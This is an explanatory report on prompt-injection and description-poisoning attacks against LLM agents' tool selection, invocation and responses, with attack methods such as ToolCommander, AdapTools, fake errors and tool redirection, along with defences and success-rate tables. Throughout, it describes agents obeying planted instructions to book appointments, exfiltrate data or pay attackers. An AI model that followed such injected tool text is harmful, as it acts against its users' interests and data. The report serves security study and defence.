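# Security of tool selection in LLM agents, compared with tool invocation and tool responses

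## How does an AI agent choose and use a tool?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works towards a goal by calling other software, known as its tools, such as a search engine, a database, a payment service or a function that reads files. On its own, a language model only produces text, based on its training and its prompt. Tools let it look up today's prices or send an email.

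Many of these tools come from people the user doesn't know. A dishonest tool author, or anyone who can put text where the agent will read it, can try to make the agent act against its user's interests. One way is to tamper with what a tool returns. Another is to attack tool selection by publishing a malicious tool and getting the agent to choose it over legitimate ones.

### One request, four stages

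*Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides tool use into four stages. It shows GPT-4, an older model, going through all four to find the value in Chinese yuan of 5 ounces of gold plus a million Amazon shares.

**Task planning.** GPT-4 split the request into three questions: the dollar price of an ounce of gold, the dollar price of an Amazon share, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the yuan. All three change daily, so the model could not answer from its training.

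In the tool selection step, GPT-4 received three candidate tools for the gold question, each with a name and a one-line description. One offered live metal prices, another offered news from the publishing site Medium, and the third listed recent cryptocurrency videos. GPT-4 picked the metal-price tool.

**Invocation.** The chosen tool required two arguments, the item to price and the currency. GPT-4 filled them with the codes for gold and US dollars. The model only writes the text of such a call. The application around it, called the host, sends the call to the tool, which then runs.

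**Response.** The tools returned 130 dollars for the share, 1,919.76 dollars for the gold and an exchange rate of 7.24. GPT-4 combined these into an answer of 941,269,495.87 yuan, which is about half a yuan too high because the model did the multiplication itself and slightly miscalculated the gold's value. The error is harmless, but it shows that the user receives the model's account of the tool outputs rather than the outputs themselves.

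The example passes through each stage once. Qu and colleagues contrast this with an iterative pattern, in which the model revises its plan after every result. Agents now generally work iteratively. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found a loop of model output and tool execution in all of them. In such a loop, each tool's result is part of the model's input when it plans the next step and picks the next tool, so text that arrives at the response stage can affect a later selection.

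### What a tool entry contains

The model normally makes its choice without inspecting the program behind a tool. It goes by the tool entry: a name, a description and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. Here is an entry for an invented exchange-rate tool:

```json
{
  "name": "exchange_rates",
  "description": "Returns the latest rate between two currencies.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
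    "properties": {
      "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Code, e.g. USD"},
      "to":   {"type": "string", "description": "Code, e.g. CNY"}
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The format comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools and describes them in natural language to any agent that connects. Eight of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined support MCP.

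The server's developer writes the whole entry, including the description of each argument. The protocol's schema, as reproduced on the code documentation site docs.rs, requires only the name and the argument list, and it compares the description to a "hint" for the model. An entry may also carry annotations, such as a flag that marks the tool as read-only. Annotations, like descriptions, can be false. In a March post on these flags, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

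Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool use, sets out the order of messages. The agent's side requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns the entries. The model selects a tool, the agent's side sends a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. A server can also announce at any time that its list has changed, and the agent may then fetch the entries again. The entry a model reads may therefore differ from the one a user saw when installing the server.

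Developers advertise their servers in registries, which are public catalogues where users and agents get tools. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) name three in *Subverting Tool Arguments*: MCP Registry, MCP Market and MCP Servers. They point out that an attacker can imitate a benign tool's entry from such a registry and publish the imitation. An agent's tool pool consists of all the entries available to it, across all servers.

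According to Dai and colleagues, the model usually reads tool entries in its system prompt. The host collects the entries from all connected servers and puts them there before the agent handles any request. The system prompt comes at the start of the model's context (everything the model can read as it writes) and normally holds the agent developer's own instructions.

### Why large pools need two steps

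Loading every tool's entry works for a dozen tools, but for a hundred it uses a lot of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) puts a typical entry at 200 to 500 tokens. With 120 tools at 395 tokens each, and every entry sent again on each of 30 turns, a conversation uses about 1.42 million tokens on tool entries alone. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once more than 30 to 50 are available, according to *Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

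Systems with large pools therefore split selection in two. A retriever, which is a search component, scores the entries against the request and passes on the k best matches, the shortlist. A language model, the selector, then reads the shortlist and picks one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, give both steps in a compact notation. Let $q$ be the request and $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$ the tool pool. Retrieval is

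$$D_k = \operatorname{Top-}k_{\,d_j \in D}\; \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q),\, f_d(d_j)\big)$$

where $f_q$ and $f_d$ are encoders, neural networks that turn the request and each entry into lists of numbers (vectors). $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how alike two vectors are. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which for texts on the same subject comes out close to 1. Older retrievers such as BM25 skip the encoders and score the words that request and entry have in common.

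Selection is

$$E(p_{\text{header}} \oplus q \oplus d_1 \oplus \dots \oplus d_k \oplus p_{\text{trailer}}) = o_{d^*}$$

Here $E$ is the selector, $\oplus$ joins texts end to end, and $o_{d^*}$ is an output that names the chosen tool $d^*$. The header contains the instruction to choose the most suitable tool, and the trailer contains the instruction to give exactly one name from the list. The one-name requirement is part of the experimental set-up; an agent in use can also decide that no tool fits. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) includes this option in its definition of selection and distinguishes two kinds of failure, passing over the right tool and choosing a wrong one.

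The third question from the gold example, which asks for the current rate between the dollar and the yuan, can illustrate the two steps with a pool of six tools and k = 3. In this simplified case, the encoders produce just three numbers per text, for how much it concerns money, conversion and live data. Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings. The request gets (2, 2, 1).

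| Tool entry | Vector | Cosine with request | In shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `currency_converter`: converts a sum at a rate you supply | (2, 2, 0) | 0.94 | yes |
| `exchange_rates`: returns the latest rate | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | yes |
| `stock_quotes`: returns share prices | (2, 0, 1) | 0.75 | yes |
| `unit_converter`: converts weights and lengths | (0, 3, 0) | 0.67 | no |
| `flight_prices`: finds current fares | (1, 0, 2) | 0.60 | no |
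| `weather_now`: reports local weather | (0, 0, 3) | 0.33 | no |

The retriever ranks `currency_converter` first, even though that tool is no use here because it needs the rate that the user wants to know. A selector that reads the three descriptions can pick `exchange_rates` instead. The retriever ranks tools by how closely their descriptions resemble the query, and the selector then judges which of the retrieved tools suits the task.

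Suppose someone publishes a seventh tool. If it scores below 0.75, the selector never receives it, however persuasive its description is. If it scores above 0.75, it replaces `stock_quotes` on the list, but the selector still has to choose it over `exchange_rates`. An attacker therefore needs the same few lines of text to get the tool onto the list and to get the selector to choose it.

Honest developers face the same obstacles. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a tool search that works with Claude, ChatGPT and other clients. The paper acknowledges that the search may systematically miss poorly described tools and has no way to detect when this happens.

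Deployed systems depart from the formulas in a few ways. In Anthropic's version, the model first sees little more than a search tool. It writes its own search query, gets back the three to five best matches, and only then receives their full entries. The $q$ that the retriever scores is therefore the model's wording of what it needs, which may differ a good deal from the user's. The search covers the names and descriptions of arguments as well as the tool's main description. *Tool search* in Nous Research's Hermes agent returns five tools by default and at most 25. When the pool is small, many agents skip retrieval and give the selector every tool.

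### Instructions and data in one context

By the time an agent calls a tool, its context holds the developer's instructions, tool entries from various servers and the user's request. Tool outputs enter the context as they arrive. Dai and colleagues stress that a language model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with no strict separation between text that instructs and text that only describes. Developers mark off the parts with tags and role labels, but these are tokens too, and how closely the model follows them depends on its training. The MCP maintainers wrote in their March post that models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's.

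Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as input that tricks a model into disregarding its original instructions. The broader definition suits tools better because a hostile tool entry can add an instruction without overriding the original ones. The injected text may be in a web page or email that a tool fetches, or in the tool entry itself, which the model reads before any tool runs.

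Description poisoning means writing or altering a tool's description so that it steers the agent against the user's interest. Some poisoned descriptions contain commands and count as prompt injections. Others just exaggerate how good the tool is.

Researchers usually measure attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached. Over $N$ trials,

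$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{goal reached in trial } i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The catch is in the word "goal". For Shi and colleagues an attack succeeds when the selector names the attacker's tool. Dai and colleagues demand more: the agent must call the targeted tool and also pass it a value the attacker chose. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, a test suite with twelve types of attack, success means that the agent carries out a malicious action, which depending on the attack can be a call to the wrong tool or the killing of a process on the user's machine. An ASR of 60% in one study and 40% in another may say nothing about which attack is the more dangerous.

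A further complication with selection is that the selector may choose a tool even if nobody has tampered with its text. *SEEM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by reporting how often the selector used a tool before and after the researchers changed its text. With GPT-4o as the selector, the share rose from 22% to 30%. Reporting only the 30% as a success rate would credit the attack with many choices that the selector would have made anyway.

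### Where an outsider can interfere

Not all papers divide the process into the same stages. Chen and colleagues use the same four stages as Qu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues count planning, selection and calling, and leave out the response. Zhang and colleagues use planning, invocation and response, and classify attacks on the choice of tool under planning. This makes some sense, since a model that has all its tools in view often plans and chooses in one step. *Planning and Editing What You Retrieve for Enhanced Tool Learning* (Huang, Jung and Chen, 2024) uses a single component both to break up the request and to pick among the retrieved tools.

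This report treats planning and selection separately because a tool entry can corrupt an agent's plan even if the agent never chooses that tool. Retrieval is also a separate mechanism, with its own weaknesses.

| Stage | What an outsider can control | Decision it influences | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning | Descriptions of any tools already in the context; content left over from earlier steps | Which sub-tasks the agent sets itself, and in what order | The agent adds a step that the user never asked for |
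| Tool selection | Name, description and argument text of a published entry | Which entries reach the shortlist, and which one the selector picks | The user's task and data go to a hostile or inferior tool |
| Invocation | Argument list and argument descriptions; the code on the attacker's own server | Which values the model fills in | Private data leave in an argument, or an honest payment tool pays the wrong person |
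| Response | Tool outputs, including web pages, emails and error messages | What the agent tells the user, and what it does next | A false answer, or further calls that the user did not authorise |

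## What can a malicious tool response do, and what limits it?

An attacker may own a tool and control everything it returns, or a legitimate tool may return a web page, email or database record that an outsider has poisoned. When the returned text contains instructions for the model, researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in content the agent fetched. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists documents, web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results among the possible carriers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found prompt injection among the most heavily covered threats.

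An attacker who posts a product review controls only part of what the tool returns, but anyone can post one. The owner of a malicious tool controls the whole response and can disguise it as an error message or a system notice. But the owner must first get the agent to call the tool, which depends on tool selection.

### How returned text becomes an instruction

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent whether a certain dentist has good reviews. The attack goes like this:

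1. The attacker posts a review of the dentist. Its text asks for an appointment to be booked.
2. The user asks the question, and the model calls the review tool, which works exactly as it should.
3. The host adds the reviews to the model's context, after the user's question.
4. The model works out what to write next from the whole context. Its training has taught it to carry out requests, and the review is worded as one. Nothing in the sequence of tokens reliably marks it as a stranger's.
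5. The model writes a call to the booking tool. The host receives a well-formed call from its own agent and runs it on the user's account.
6. The confirmation enters the context, and the model writes its answer to the user.

The agent's final reply may or may not mention the appointment. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a 2026 conference paper, splits the attack success rate (ASR) by whether the agent reports the attack in that reply. The usual ASR counts both cases the same, although a user who reads about an unwanted booking can still cancel it.

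A false response can also do harm, even if it contains no instructions. If a currency tool returns the wrong rate, the agent will probably pass it on, and a defence that looks for injected commands won't detect it.

### False errors, impersonation and redirection

Zhang and colleagues' MCP test suite includes three attacks that require the attacker to own the tool. In the user impersonation attack, the tool returns a message worded as if it came from the user, saying that the old task is finished and a more urgent one needs doing. In the false error attack, the tool reports a failure and makes its result conditional on a further step, such as ending a process on the user's machine. Agents can't just ignore error messages, because real ones often include instructions for repairing a call.

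Redirection, which Zhang and colleagues call tool transfer, uses two tools. The agent calls a relay tool and reads in its response that another tool has replaced it. The agent then calls the replacement, which carries out the attack. This bypasses ordinary selection because the agent chooses the second tool based on the first one's output, even if the second tool's description fits the request poorly.

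*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called SIREN that includes a more harmful kind of false error. In one case, a file reader returns a notice that exact payment amounts are blocked, along with a recipient and a sum to use instead. The agent then puts the attacker's values into a call to the payment tool. Without any defence, such errors succeeded in 67.3% of 150 cases with Qwen3-max as the agent's model and in 48.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fabricated alarms, such as one claiming a system crash that only a small transfer can repair, succeeded more often, in 75.4% and 56.6% of 272 cases, respectively.

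SIREN also contains 949 cases in which a legitimate tool returns poisoned data, where the rates were 38.9% for Qwen3-max and 16.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. We can't attribute the whole gap to who owns the tool, because the wording and the attackers' goals also differed. Still, models seem more likely to obey a response that looks like part of the system itself than a stray command in an email.

### The early tests

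Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built. In the Bing Chat tests, they hid instructions in the comments of a web page, where the chatbot in the browser's sidebar could read them but a human visitor would not see them. One injection made the chatbot persuade a user to reveal their name, which it then put into a link to the attacker's site. In a test application with email access, a malicious email made the model read the address book and forward the injection to the user's contacts. In another test application, the model saved the injection to its long-term memory and retrieved it in a later session.

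These demonstrations did not include success rates. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat followed instructions in web pages, although its filters blocked the same instructions when a user typed them. Their attacks on the code assistant GitHub Copilot were weaker, because injections in code comments could work but lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

Zhan and colleagues measured such attacks a year later. They combined 17 user requests, each with its own tool, with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions aimed to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a front door, and 32 aimed to steal data. The attacker could write only in fields that an outsider could plausibly fill, which in the dentist example meant the text of the review but not the star rating. Each test began after the agent had received the poisoned output,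 so it measured only the agent's reaction.

A GPT-4 agent that learned tool use from its prompt obeyed malicious instructions in tool responses in 23.6% of valid trials. The rate rose to 47.0% when a stock phrase telling the model to disregard earlier instructions preceded the attack. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained for tool calls obeyed in 6.6% of trials without the phrase and 7.1% with it. With Claude 2, the phrase lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%. Data theft took two steps, fetching the data and sending it to the attacker. The prompted GPT-4 agent fetched the data in about a third of cases, and once it had the data, it emailed it to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

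*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls, in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. Ordinary program code then checks the outcome, such as whether the money has left the account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

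Debenedetti and colleagues' standard attack was a polite note, supposedly from the user, asking the agent to do something else first. It succeeded in 47.7% of tests on GPT-4o, 33.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11.3% on Claude 3 Opus and 1.0% on Command R+. More capable models were generally easier to attack. They suspect this is partly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they try to do it.

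The attack's success depended heavily on its wording and also on its position. Three other injection texts each had an attack success rate (ASR) below 6% on GPT-4o, and addressing GPT-4o as Claude cut the attack's success by about half. Injected text worked best near the end of a tool's output. A low ASR may therefore only mean that the attack was badly written.

### Attacks that adjust to their target

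An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the model or the defence. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used such attacks to bypass all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *AdapTools*, after first studying why agents refuse injections. Qwen3-8B's reasoning suggests that it most often rejected older injections as a security risk (29.3% of failures) or a distraction (24.3%), and sometimes because the attacker's tool was unrelated to the task (8.7%).

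AdapTools has a component for each problem. In the first, a language model writes the injected text, following a strategy from a library that starts out empty. If the agent refuses, another model reads the agent's reasoning, works out the cause and revises the strategy. Strategies that succeed go into the library, and the system merges similar ones so that they carry over to new tasks. Formally, the attacker looks for the text $p_a$ that solves

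$$\max_{p_a} \; P\big(a_{t+1} = f_a \mid \tau_t,\; o_t \oplus p_a\big)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the agent's history so far, $o_t$ is the honest tool output, and $f_a$ is the tool the attacker wants the agent to call as its next action $a_{t+1}$.

The second component picks $f_a$. It uses records of normal agent runs to estimate which tool usually follows the one just called, then chooses the harmful tool whose description is closest to the expected tool's. For example, an agent ordering coffee is less likely to refuse a money transfer than a file deletion. This step raised the ASR from 21.4% to 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% on Qwen3-8B. For this step, the attacker must know which tool the agent called last, as the owner of a malicious server might.

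The table gives ASRs in percent on the researchers' own dataset. AutoHijacker is an earlier automated attack, which they rebuilt because its code was not public. The last two columns show the ASRs of AdapTools against agents with a defence.

| Model | AutoHijacker | AdapTools | AdapTools against MELON | AdapTools against a trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 26.1 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
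| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.4 | 35.4 | 18.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 60.6 | 33.7 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 44.4 | 23.0 | 26.7 |
| Mistral 8B | 47.4 | 69.3 | 36.4 | 41.3 |

The small open models are the most vulnerable here, the reverse of what AgentDojo found. One likely reason is that some newer models reason before they act. An older attack succeeded against Qwen3-8B 19.4% of the time with reasoning on and 26.1% with it off.

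OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since, so these percentages are a poor guide to the exact risk in late 2026. Attack methods have also advanced. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two automated methods to AgentDojo. TAP, which only needs to query the model and refines its text by trial and error, reached 45.2%, well ahead of GCG, which computes its text from the model's internal weights. This makes defense harder, since attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial model. The paper also cites a large attack competition that found agents of every model family vulnerable, although attacks carried over poorly between open and frontier models.

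*Divide and Inject* (2026) splits a malicious instruction into fragments and scatters them through a long text. A search loop refines the attack based on what the agent does. The method also works when the fragments are in separate tool outputs, so a filter that inspects outputs one at a time may never receive a complete instruction.

### Teaching the model, or checking its input

The simplest defence is to put markers around tool outputs and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this against poisoned data. It lowered the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 16.7% to 9.8%, but made no real difference on Qwen3-max (38.9% without the markers, 39.8% with them).

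*StruQ* (2024) builds the separation into the model's training. A front-end puts the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate, marked parts of the input. The model trains on examples in this format, some with instructions planted in the data, and learns to answer only the prompt. StruQ models were secure against a wide range of injections written by people, with minimal loss of usefulness. They were more resistant to injections generated by an optimisation program, but not secure against them. The method starts from a model that has not yet had instruction training, so model developers can use it, but it is of little use to someone building an agent on a rented model.

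SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. One answer does the user's task and the other follows the injected instruction, and the training makes the model more likely to give the first.

Both methods protect the prompt from the data, so it matters whether tool descriptions are in the prompt or the data. Most agents put them in the system prompt, which is trusted. A command in a description would then reach the model with the developer's authority. Shi and colleagues found both methods insufficient against attacks on tool selection.

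Detectors screen what the model reads without changing the model itself. The one in AgentDojo is a small classifier that scans every tool output and stops the agent if it finds an injection. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. MELON, one of the two defences in the AdapTools table, runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call must have come from the tool output. Against AdapTools, MELON roughly halved the ASR on most models, while the other defence, a trained detector, cut it by a third to two fifths.

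### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A more radical approach is to decide what the agent may do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a basic version, the tool filter, in which the model reads the request, lists the tools it will need and loses access to all others. An agent asked to summarise emails can then still read them but has no tool for sending any. The filter cut the ASR on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%.

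The filter fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example because the task itself is in an email. It also fails when the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of AgentDojo's tests. Debenedetti and colleagues also point out that if an agent keeps its context from one task to the next, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

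CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others, goes further. One model sees only the user's request and the available tools, and writes the complete plan as a small program. A second model, which cannot call any tools, reads the untrusted outputs and extracts values such as a date or an address. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks this against security rules before each tool call. A poisoned web page can still supply a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

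Lin and colleagues object that a fixed plan leaves the agent unable to adapt when something unexpected happens. Their system, VIGIL, lets the agent keep planning but checks each step before it takes effect. A model first derives limits from the user's request alone. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments go only to merchants. A second component rewrites tool descriptions and tool feedback as neutral statements, without commands or urgency. The agent then drafts several courses of action, and a verifier checks whether each one stays within the limits and is needed for the request. If a draft fails, the agent goes back and tries another.

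The next table shows how these defences performed on SIREN with Qwen3-max, in percent. It also includes DRIFT, a defence that updates its security rules as the agent works.

| Defence | ASR, poisoned data | ASR, fabricated alarm | ASR, false error | Tasks completed without attack | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 75.4 | 67.3 | 79.6 | trusted |
| Trained detector | 8.1 | 7.7 | 32.7 | 43.9 | mostly let through |
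| Tool filter | 0.1 | 0.4 | 43.3 | 45.9 | trusted |
| MELON | 0.2 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 71.4 | trusted |
| DRIFT | 14.1 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 76.5 | trusted |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 46.8 | trusted |
| VIGIL | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 74.5 | rewritten and checked |

The tool filter's poor result on false errors makes sense, because those attacks change the arguments of a payment the agent was going to make anyway. CaMeL stopped all these attacks, but the agent completed only 2.0% of the users' tasks in those tests. With VIGIL, the agent completed 14.7%, hardly more than with no defence (13.3%).

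VIGIL's developers ran these comparisons, and CaMeL's own team might have got better results from CaMeL. SIREN's attacks are also fixed texts that nobody tuned against VIGIL. An adaptive attacker could try to fool VIGIL's verifier, which is itself a language model. VIGIL can also make agents complete fewer tasks when there is no attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the share completed from 65.3% to 40.8%.

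### Trust in the tool list

Apart from VIGIL, the defences in the table do little to check for misleading tool descriptions. The tool filter and CaMeL decide before the agent reads any untrusted data, but they read the tool descriptions and so treat them as trusted. Lin and colleagues similarly criticise MELON and DRIFT for trusting the tools' own definitions and looking for attacks only in the data.

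In SIREN's tests on Qwen3-max, commands placed in a tool's description had an ASR of 88.5% without a defence, 87.9% with MELON and 90.2% with the trained detector. CaMeL reduced it to 44.8% and VIGIL to 16.1%. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, and the tool filter, which limits the agent's tools, helped more when a description falsely presented a malicious tool as a required extra step. Such claims succeeded in 71.2% of cases without a defence, 20.1% with CaMeL and 0.5% with the tool filter. However, with either of these two defences, the agent completed fewer than 4% of the users' tasks.

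VIGIL was weaker against descriptions that contained no commands but advertised a malicious tool as a faster or more complete version of a legitimate one. On Qwen3-max, these attacks succeeded in 24.0% of cases, about as often as with the tool filter (22.4%) or CaMeL (25.1%). On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 38.0%. VIGIL's rewriting step removes commands and pressure, but a claim that a tool reads, checks and pays a bill in one go looks like an ordinary description of what the tool does.

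## Why did tool selection receive less security attention than tool outputs?

*SEEM* (Chen et al., April 2025) reported that earlier studies had concentrated on corrupting tool outputs and had largely overlooked how agents choose their tools. Four months later, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) criticized two prominent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, for placing the attacker's instructions in tool outputs. The MCPTox benchmark places them in tool descriptions.

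The two complaints differ slightly. In SEEM, Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who wants agents to choose a particular tool. In the MCPTox tests, a tool's description misleads the agent into misusing other tools, even if the agent never calls the described tool. Both papers concern text that the agent reads before it calls any tool, but only SEEM is about tool selection in the strict sense.

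### What the early benchmarks tested

InjecAgent and AgentDojo test tool selection less thoroughly than tool outputs. The attacker's text arrives only in tool results, and none of the tool entries are deceptive. Both benchmarks check whether the agent then calls a tool that the attacker wants, so they cover one way of causing a bad choice, but they can't test how an agent reacts to a deceptive entry.

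Results from these benchmarks don't carry over to tool descriptions either. MCPTox moved attack texts from the older benchmarks into descriptions, and the success rate fell to nearly 0%. It attributes this to the old texts containing only a command. An agent reads a description before it has a task, so the text must also say when to act and give a plausible reason. Someone who tested descriptions with the old texts would wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

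However, one early benchmark did test selection. *ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), released in February 2024, a month before InjecAgent, examined the safety of eleven models at three stages, which it called input, execution and output. The execution stage mostly tested how models choose a tool, and it had 110 test cases, as many as the output stage.

In half of the selection cases, some tools had their names swapped but kept their functions and parameters. The models picked the wrong tool 94.5% of the time on average. In the other half, some descriptions openly stated a danger, such as a risk of introducing viruses, and the models failed to avoid those tools 81.8% of the time. GPT-4 failed every case of both kinds, while the human testers made no mistakes.

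These tests had no attacker, though. Ye and colleagues created the confusion themselves and did not try to write an entry that would make agents prefer one tool over competing tools. By early 2024, researchers had shown that models choose tools poorly, but not that an outsider could exploit this.

### Attacks on selection before SEEM

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2024) showed this. Most of the paper is about getting the search engines Bing and Perplexity to recommend an attacker's products, but it also covers plugins, as add-on tools for chatbots were then called. The researchers created competing plugins for news and flight schedules and put manipulative claims in some of the descriptions. In tests with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, a manipulated plugin was up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as a comparable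 competitor. The researchers assumed that the plugin was already available to the model, so they did not test retrieval.

*From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ToolCommander, a December 2024 attack. The paper assumes an attacker who can publish tools on an open platform but doesn't know which other tools are there. For the attack to succeed, the retriever must shortlist the malicious tool, the model must call it, and the tool's response must then change what the agent does next. ToolCommander therefore targets both selection and the response stage.

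It has two stages:

1. The attacker publishes tools that take the user's query as an argument. Whenever an agent calls one, the attacker receives a real query.
2. The attacker uses the stolen queries to write new tools that match what people ask for. When an agent calls one of these, the response may say that other tools are out of order, or it may send the agent to a target tool that the user's task doesn't need.

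To get on the shortlist, an attacker with access to the retriever's parameters adds a string of characters to the description and adjusts the string until the entry scores highly for the target queries. An attacker without this access uses the target queries as the description.

The researchers tested ToolCommander on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real APIs, using queries containing the words "YouTube", "email" or "stock". The table gives first-stage results in percent for queries the attacker had not seen, when the attacker had access to the retriever. The model columns show how often the agent handed over the user's query.

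| Retriever | Keyword | Malicious tool on shortlist | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench's own | YouTube | 42.1 | 42.1 | 36.9 | 14.0 |
| ToolBench's own | email | 50.0 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 13.8 |
| ToolBench's own | stock | 57.6 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Contriever | YouTube | 82.5 | 75.4 | 61.4 | 14.0 |
| Contriever | email | 80.4 | 78.3 | 54.4 | 15.2 |
| Contriever | stock | 91.7 | 91.7 | 88.2 | 38.5 |

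GPT-4o mini leaked the query almost every time the retriever shortlisted a malicious tool, so the retriever was the main obstacle to the attack. Contriever, a general-purpose retriever trained on web documents, was easier to manipulate than the one trained on ToolBench's tools. Qwen2 called the malicious tools much less often than GPT-4o mini. All three models are now old.

Wang and colleagues also adapted PoisonedRAG, an attack on document search systems, to the same task. For the YouTube queries, it reached the shortlist more often than ToolCommander (63.2% against 42.1%), but Llama 3 disclosed the query in only 10.5% of cases, compared with 36.9% for ToolCommander. PoisonedRAG's entries resembled the requests closely enough to be retrieved, but the model seldom acted on them. Earlier work on poisoned document search therefore didn't establish how vulnerable tool selection was.

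The paper reports a 100% success rate for the second stage in some settings, but this counts only trials in which the agent had already called the malicious tool. With Contriever and the stock queries, for example, GPT-4o mini called the malicious tool for only 34.5% of the queries. False reports of broken tools then worked 98.75% of the time, so the attack disrupted about a third of all queries.

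ToolCommander was also much weaker without access to the retriever. On unseen queries, ToolBench's retriever shortlisted the second-stage tools for 5.3% of YouTube queries (38.6% with access), 26.1% of email queries (46.4% with access) and 18.8% of stock queries (56.3% with access). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack relies on a platform with little vetting and that inspection could expose the tools.

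### Two "first" attacks in one month

SEEM and ToolHijacker both appeared in April 2025, and both papers claim to present the first attack of its kind. Chen and colleagues call SEEM "the first black-box text attack on tool selection", where black-box means that the attacker can query the system but can't look inside it. Shi and colleagues call ToolHijacker the first prompt injection attack on tool selection in a "no-box" scenario, where the attacker can't even send queries. In their list of contributions, they leave out "no-box" and call it the first prompt injection attack on tool selection.

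| Attack | Date | Access to the target | What the attacker changes | Steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues | June 2024 | Can query the model | Description of the attacker's own plugin | Model's choice only |
| ToolCommander | December 2024 | None to the model; full or limited access to the retriever | Publishes many tools and controls their responses | Retrieval, choice and response |
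| SEEM | April 2025 | Can query the system and see rankings or probabilities | Wording of one existing tool's text | Retrieval and choice, tested separately |
| ToolHijacker | April 2025 | None | Publishes one new entry | Retrieval and choice together |

The broad claims are inaccurate. Nestaas and colleagues used a black-box attack to influence a model's choice between plugins ten months before SEEM. Shi and colleagues also cite JudgeDeceiver, an attack several of them published in 2024, as a way to manipulate tool selection, although it doesn't deal with retrieval.

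ToolHijacker's narrower claim is more convincing. ToolCommander is the most similar attack, since its attacker also never queries the target model. But ToolCommander's best results depended on access to the retriever, and its tests gave the attacker real queries from the same dataset. ToolHijacker's attacker has to guess how users will phrase a request, prepares the tool entry on stand-in models, and gets no feedback from the target.

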